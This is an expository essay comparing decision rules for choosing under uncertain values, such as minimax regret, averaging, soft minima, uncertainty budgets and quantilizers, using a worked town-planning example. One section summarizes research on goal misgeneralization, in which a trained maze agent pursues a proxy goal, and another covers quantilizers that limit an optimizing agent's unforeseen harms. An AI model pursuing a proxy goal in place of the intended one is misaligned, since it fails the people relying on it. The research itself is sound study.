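The regret of an option x under a utility function u is V(u) − u(x), where V(u) is again the best score of any available option under u. The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, chooses the option whose largest regret across the value set is smallest.

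V is convex and an option's score is linear, so regret is convex in u. By Bauer's principle its maximum occurs at an extreme point, so there is no need to check the interior of the set. But the regret rule usually involves more of the extreme points than maximin does. Plans A, B and C all have their lowest scores at t = −a, so the other end of the interval has no effect on maximin. A cautious plan's regret is often largest at that end, where the council misses out on valuable visitors. The table shows this for weights from −2 to 1.

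| Plan | Regret at t = −2 | Regret at t = 1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 9 |

Minimax regret selects A, while maximin selects B. With b = 1, minimax regret selects A until a exceeds 7/3, then B until a exceeds 12, and then C. Maximin switches earlier, at 2/3 and 3. The upper end also affects minimax regret, which would switch from A to B at a = 11/6 if b were 0.5.

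Minimax regret switches options later than maximin as the set widens, so it loses less when the set wrongly includes a weight and more when the set wrongly excludes one. If the true weight is 0.5 and the council wrongly admits weights down to −4, minimax regret selects B and loses 3.5 points, while maximin selects C and loses 7. But if the set stops at −2 and the true weight is −3, minimax regret selects A, which scores −2, while maximin selects B, which scores 5.

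Regret also doesn't depend on where a function's zero point is, because subtracting a constant from the function lowers V(u) and every option's score by the same amount. Across the four versions of the residents' and hotel owners' scores, maximin alternates between B and A, but minimax regret selects A every time. The scale still matters, since multiplying the residents' original scores by more than 5 makes the council choose B.

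In exchange, the choice depends on which options are available. Let a = b = 1, without lotteries. The council then chooses A. If someone proposes plan D, the best score at t = −1 rises from 7 to 12, and A's largest regret rises from 1 to 6. B's largest regret stays at 5, and D's is 8. The council now chooses B, although A and B haven't changed and it doesn't choose D. Someone who prefers B could cause this switch by proposing D.

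Minimax regret depends on the set's edges even when a complete hedge is available. With lotteries allowed, it selects A with probability 4/7 and D with probability 3/7, which makes the regret 24/7 at both ends. If a rises from 1 to 4, the probability of A falls to 8/35, or about 0.23. The maximin lottery is the same in both cases because it has the same score at every weight, but its regret still varies because V differs from one function to another.

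### Regret in training

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to reinforcement learning. It studies goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a proxy goal that coincided with the intended one during training. In the main example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is in the top left corner of nearly every training maze. A mouse that always runs to that corner does well in training but badly when the cheese is elsewhere. The set here contains mazes instead of utility functions. The reward for reaching the cheese stays fixed, and a second program, the adversary, picks mazes for the mouse to train on.

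Standard training maximizes the average score over a fixed mixture of mazes. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of the mazes. Always running to the corner lowers the average by at most 0.01, so a training process that stops within 0.01 of the best average may settle on that policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this, and prove that minimax regret rules out such policies. The mouse can see the maze, so some policy is best in every maze and has no regret anywhere. The smallest possible maximum regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has expected regret of at most ε in every maze, including the ones it meets after training.

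Maximin fails here, for a reason that also applies to value sets. In some mazes walls cut off the cheese, so every policy scores 0. Because no score is negative, every policy's lowest score is then 0, and maximin cannot distinguish between them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained mice against an adversary that looked for low scores. For most training mixtures, about 80 percent of the mazes it collected were unsolvable, compared with about 18 percent of the ordinary mazes. The mice then did badly even in ordinary mazes. Every policy has zero regret in an unsolvable maze, so an adversary that looks for high regret has no reason to choose one. Likewise, if the council added a function that scores every plan 0, plans A, B and C would all tie under maximin when a is below 2.5, but their regrets would stay the same.

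In two of the three grid worlds tested, standard training produced misgeneralization until about 10 percent of the training mazes separated the two goals. In the third, it did so until about 1 percent did. Regret-based methods usually needed fewer such mazes. The strongest one, which used the exact best score for each maze, generalized well in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001 percent.

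Without that knowledge, the method had to estimate the best score from the highest one achieved so far. In the most complex world, where high scores rarely happen by chance, it then did worse than standard training. A council with thousands of possible plans would have the same difficulty, because it can't calculate regret without knowing V. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe another weakness in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, and propose a refinement to fix it. Once an agent reaches its regret bound, the adversary keeps selecting only the situations where regret cannot fall further, and learning stalls in the others. This resembles the way maximin can rank a dominated option equal to the one that dominates it.

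These results support minimax regret over situations when the goal is correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward signal in the rare mazes that matter, and they acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such cases. The theorem therefore does not help a council whose utility functions are in doubt.

### Averaging instead of minimizing

Under another rule, the agent assigns each function in the value set a probability and chooses the option with the highest average score. The weighted average of the functions is itself a mixture, so the agent acts as if that single function, usually in the set's interior, were true. If every weight t between −a and b is equally likely, that function has t = (b − a)/2.

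With b = 1, this average selects A until a exceeds 7/3, then B until a exceeds 7. Minimax regret also stops selecting A at 7/3, because A's lead over B is linear in t and both rules prefer A to B as long as A's lead at the upper end is greater than its deficit at the lower end. Minimax regret no longer follows this comparison once a exceeds 3, where C is the best plan at the lower end.

Treating all weights as equally likely still lets the edges influence the decision, because moving either end by 1 moves the average weight by 0.5. Other probabilities reduce this dependence much further. If the council's beliefs follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, discarding every weight below −0.48 raises the average only to 0.53. The council would choose B over A only if it were wrong about the mean by more than 1.17.

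Stuart Armstrong has argued that averaging is generally better than taking a minimum. Suppose someone has a good reason to prefer the minimum, such as a disaster that the average would risk. They can ask how bad that problem is and how much they would give up to avoid it, then build the answers into the utility functions and their probabilities. The average then accounts for the problem while still weighing it against other gains. Taking the minimum doesn't allow that comparison, because it uses no information about how much one loss matters relative to another.

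Armstrong illustrates this with goods that add up and goods that are necessary, meaning that everything else is worthless without them. If one of a thousand variables is necessary and nobody knows which, losing any one of them counts as losing a thousandth of the total under an average, but as losing everything under the minimum. If one is already gone, an agent using the minimum will sacrifice almost any amount of the other goods for a tiny chance of restoring it.

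A version for the town uses two views. Under the first, a plan's score is its income. Under the second, its score is its income if the old pier is standing and 0 otherwise. A storm has already destroyed the pier. The council can keep an income of 100, or spend 99 of it trying to rebuild the pier, with a one in a million chance of success.

| Choice | First view | Second view | Lowest score | Average score |
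|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the income | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Try to rebuild | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | about 0.5 |

Maximin selects the attempt to rebuild. Averaging over the two views would keep the income unless the council were almost certain of the second view. Minimax regret also keeps the income, since giving up the attempt lowers utility by only a millionth of a point under the second view.

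The argument is strong when people can say what worries them and roughly how likely it is. Wald recommended his rule for cases where they cannot. By the minimax theorem, the maximin option also maximizes some weighted average of the utility functions, called the least favorable function, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone can defend different weights.

The weights can also be wrong. The *AISC team report* shows that an agent with ideal beliefs would not be systematically disappointed by the options it chose, however hard it optimized. Real agents only have an estimate of those beliefs, so they optimize a proxy for the ideal average, and Goodhart's law applies to that proxy. Putting probabilities on the possible weights would create the same problem, because those probabilities would also be estimates. In the team's simulated example, some actions had proxy scores that barely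 tracked their true value, and an agent that assumed all actions were alike in this respect still overrated those with the highest proxy scores.

Armstrong accepts that averaging cannot help with a variable that every function omits. In his model, putting a variable in the wrong category, such as treating a necessary good as merely additive, also causes large losses. A moderate error in a probability usually does little harm because it only rescales one term, but it can matter near a tie. With plan D available and b = 1, the uniform average selects A when a is 1.28 and D when a is 1.29, and the two plans have opposite effects on visitors. A lottery over plans never has a higher average utility than the best single plan, so averaging doesn't hedge between A and D.

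### Soft minima

A soft minimum is a compromise between the average and the minimum. Hahami and colleagues use one, the formula with β, to combine the scores of several reward models, and the council could apply it to its utility functions. Like an average, it requires probabilities. If an option's score follows a normal distribution, the formula equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

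With the same normal beliefs about t as before, the variance of the score is 4 for plan A, 0.25 for B and 0 for C, so the soft minima are

12 − 2/β for A, 8.5 − 0.125/β for B, and 5 for C.

The council chooses A if β is above 0.54, B if it is between 0.036 and 0.54, and C if it is below 0.036. This calculation uses no interval, and β determines the choice as the lower end of the interval did before. β is in the same units as the scores, so changing the scale of every utility function changes what a given β means.

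The adversary in the formula changes the probabilities more for an option with more at risk. At β = 1, it shifts the average weight on visitors from 0.5 to −0.5 for plan A, but only to 0.25 for plan B. The soft minimum therefore limits how large a plan should be. At a = 1, larger versions of A always score higher under maximin, but the soft minimum of k copies of A is 12k − 2k²/β, which is highest at k = 3β.

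If the beliefs give no probability to weights beyond an edge, the edge keeps much of its influence over exposed plans. When every weight between −1 and 1 is equally likely and β = 1, moving the lower end to −2 reduces A's soft minimum by 3.6 points and its robust value by 4. For B, the soft minimum falls by 0.7 and the robust value by 1. As β gets smaller, the falls in the soft minimum approach those in the robust value.

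The formula is reliable only if the distribution it uses is accurate. When β is small, one unusually low score can dominate the result. Hahami and colleagues also point out that the usual way of training reward models gives a 51 percent preference and a 99 percent preference the same label, which worsens the models' estimates of their own uncertainty. For scores with heavy tails, they suggest rules based on the lower part of the distribution, such as the average of the worst tenth of scores. In the example with weights from −1 to 1, the worst tenth for A and B has an average weight of −0.9, so the council would choose B. It would choose A if it averaged over more than the worst third.

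Uncertainty alone does not justify the pessimism. The same paper uses a Bayesian argument to derive a formula with the opposite signs, which raises the score of an uncertain answer above its average. The score falls below the average only if one adds the adversary, so a council that uses a soft minimum has to justify its caution as well as its choice of β.

### Budgets of uncertainty

*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) keeps the minimum but changes the set, to reduce how much performance robust methods sacrifice. In the town, choosing B over A at a = 1 lowers the score at the central estimate from 12 to 8.5, so the price of robustness is 3.5 points.

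Their method sets a budget, usually written Γ, for how many of the uncertain numbers can take their worst values at once. A box is the case where all of them can. The robust value of an option is its central score minus its Γ largest penalties, and a fractional Γ also counts part of the next largest. The problem can still be written as a linear program. In the version of the town with illuminated signs, if each weight can be off by 1, each plan has the same robust value at Γ = 2 as under the square of permitted deviations, and the same value at Γ = 1 as under the diamond. The council therefore chooses A at Γ = 1 and B at Γ = 2, switching at about Γ = 1.17.

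The method has the most effect when an option depends on many doubtful weights. Suppose a plan has a central score of 30 and provides one unit of each of 20 features, and each feature's weight could be off by up to 1. With the box, the plan's robust value is 10, its score if all 20 weights are at their worst. With Γ = 11, the robust value is 19. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the chance that the true score is below 19 is at most e^(−Γ²/40), or less than 5 percent.

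But a budget does not help with a single badly placed edge. If a plan depends only on visitors, any Γ of at least 1 leaves its robust value unchanged, so −a has as much influence as before. The probability guarantee also requires the uncertain values to vary independently. A recession might reduce the value of visitors, signs and new shops together, and a budget that rules out that combination does so wrongly.

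### Sets that depend on the stakes

Brian Hill, an economist at HEC Paris, uses many sets instead of one. In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) proposes that the larger the stakes of a decision, the more confident a person must be in a judgement before using it. He represents her confidence with what Hill (2022) describes as a nested family of sets of probability measures. The smaller sets reflect her tentative judgements as well as her firm ones. The larger sets reflect only the judgements she is more confident in, so they rule out fewer probability measures. The stakes determine which set applies, and she can then use the maximin rule on that set.

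The same idea works for weights. With the normal beliefs about t, the council could use the middle 95 percent for ordinary decisions, with a lower end of −0.48, and the middle 99 percent for major ones, with a lower end of −0.79. It would choose A at the plans' normal size, but B if every plan were ten times as large and it counted the decision as major. A fixed set would lead to the same choice at both sizes, because every robust value would be multiplied by ten.

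This rule is a reasonable response to weak grounding. The least supported functions don't affect small decisions, where a mistake does little harm, but they can still prevent a disaster. However, wrongly including a function also does more harm as the stakes grow, so the rule is most convincing when large losses are harder to reverse than missed gains.

The council also has to specify an edge for every level of confidence and a rule that turns stakes into confidence. It must then decide whether to measure stakes for the whole decision or for each plan. If it measures them for the whole decision, adding one plan with enormous stakes widens the set for every plan and can change the choice among the others. If it measures them for each plan, it compares scores from different sets.

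Hill has also developed a version without the extra caution. In *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016), a person has no determinate preference between two options if her confidence in the relevant beliefs doesn't match the stakes. The council would then have a reason to postpone the decision or collect more evidence, but it would need another rule if it had to choose immediately. Hill (2018) argues in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* that the confidence approach compares particularly well with other non-Bayesian rules by the usual standards of rational belief and choice.

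### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how far an agent departs from a familiar way of behaving. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and may accidentally cause a crash because its utility function doesn't count crashes.

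A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each option under some trusted behavior. It ranks the options by its utility function and then picks at random from the top share q of the base distribution. Suppose the council picked plans like A 10 percent of the time in the past, plans like B 30 percent and plans like C 60 percent. At t = 0.5, A ranks first and B second. With q = 0.4, the top 40 percent is all of A's share and all of B's, so the quantilizer picks A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4.

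The quantilizer makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was under past behavior, so the expected value of any nonnegative cost rises by a factor of at most 1/q, or 10 for q = 0.1. Suppose plans like A raise rents, at a cost of 5 points that no utility function records. This cost averaged 0.5 points under past behavior and averages 1.25 under the quantilizer, 2.5 times as much. The maximin rule over weights on visitors gives no such protection against a feature that every function omits.

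Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal under this kind of limit. If a rule must keep every possible cost within 1/q times its base level, it cannot make any option more than 1/q times as likely as it is at base, because the whole cost might fall on that option. The best such rule raises the top-ranked options to that maximum until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

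The result is a maximin choice over a particular value set. Let the true function be U − c, where U is the agent's utility function and c is an unknown cost that averages at most k under the base distribution. The extreme points of this set are U itself and the functions that load the entire cost onto one option. That cost can be 10k for A, which the base distribution selects one time in ten, but only about 1.7k for C. A lottery's robust value is its average score under U minus k times the largest factor by which it raises any option's probability:

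| Lottery | Average score under U | Largest factor | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain (q = 0.1) | 12 | 10 | 12 − 10k |
| 1/4 A, 3/4 B (q = 0.4) | 9.375 | 2.5 | 9.375 − 2.5k |
| Past behavior (q = 1) | 6.75 | 1 | 6.75 − k |

The council should choose A if k is below 0.35, the middle lottery if k is between 0.35 and 1.75, and past behavior if k is higher. The middle lottery is a partial hedge because its score is the same whether the whole cost falls on A or on B. The council has to defend only k and the base distribution, and nobody has to believe in any individual extreme function.

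The protection has limits. A quantilizer never selects an option with zero probability in the base distribution, so it would never select plan D if the council had never done anything like it. The guarantee is also relative to the base distribution. If ordinary actions have large long-term harms that equally large benefits cancel out, a quantilizer may multiply the harms without keeping the benefits.

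Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. If the council applies q = 0.4 separately to ten decisions, a harm that depends on one particular combination of choices can become 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500, times as likely. Harm that adds up across decisions is still at most 2.5 times as large in expectation. Quantilizing the whole sequence as one decision restores the 2.5 limit for every kind of harm, but the agent then has to plan all ten choices together.

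A simple way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw N options from the base distribution and take the best one, which makes no option more than N times as likely as it was under that distribution. This works when N is a hundred but not when the agent needs an option as rare as one in a billion. A comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, still describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

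### Where the dependence on the edges goes

The rules respond differently when the council moves the lower end of its interval and keeps b = 1. The table shows the choice among A, B and C under each rule. The last three rows use the normal beliefs about t or the base distribution, as above.

| Rule | Lower end −1 | Lower end −2 | Lower end −4 | What the council must also specify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
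| Maximin | B | B | C | nothing |
| Minimax regret | A | A | B | the full list of options |
| Average, all weights equally likely | A | A | B | probabilities |
| Soft minimum, β = 1, all weights equally likely | A | B | B | probabilities and β |
| Average, normal beliefs | A | A | A | the mean of t |
| Soft minimum, β = 1, normal beliefs | A | A | A | the mean and spread of t, and β |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.4 | 1/4 A, 3/4 B | 1/4 A, 3/4 B | 1/4 A, 3/4 B | a base distribution and q |

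Minimax regret, the uniform average and the soft minimum over an interval reduce the influence of the edges, so the lower end has to move further before the council gives up A. A budget of uncertainty reduces the influence of corners where many weights are wrong together, but with one doubtful weight it leads to the same choices as maximin. Hill's rule has an edge for each level of confidence, and the stakes determine which one applies.

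The last three rows do not depend on the edges, because the council no longer draws an interval. The choice depends instead on a prior, a temperature such as β, or a reference distribution. Some of these are easier to base on evidence than −a. The council can count its past decisions to find a base distribution and use a survey to estimate the mean of t. Past decisions do not determine β or q, however, and at β = 0.5 the soft minimum in the sixth row selects B.
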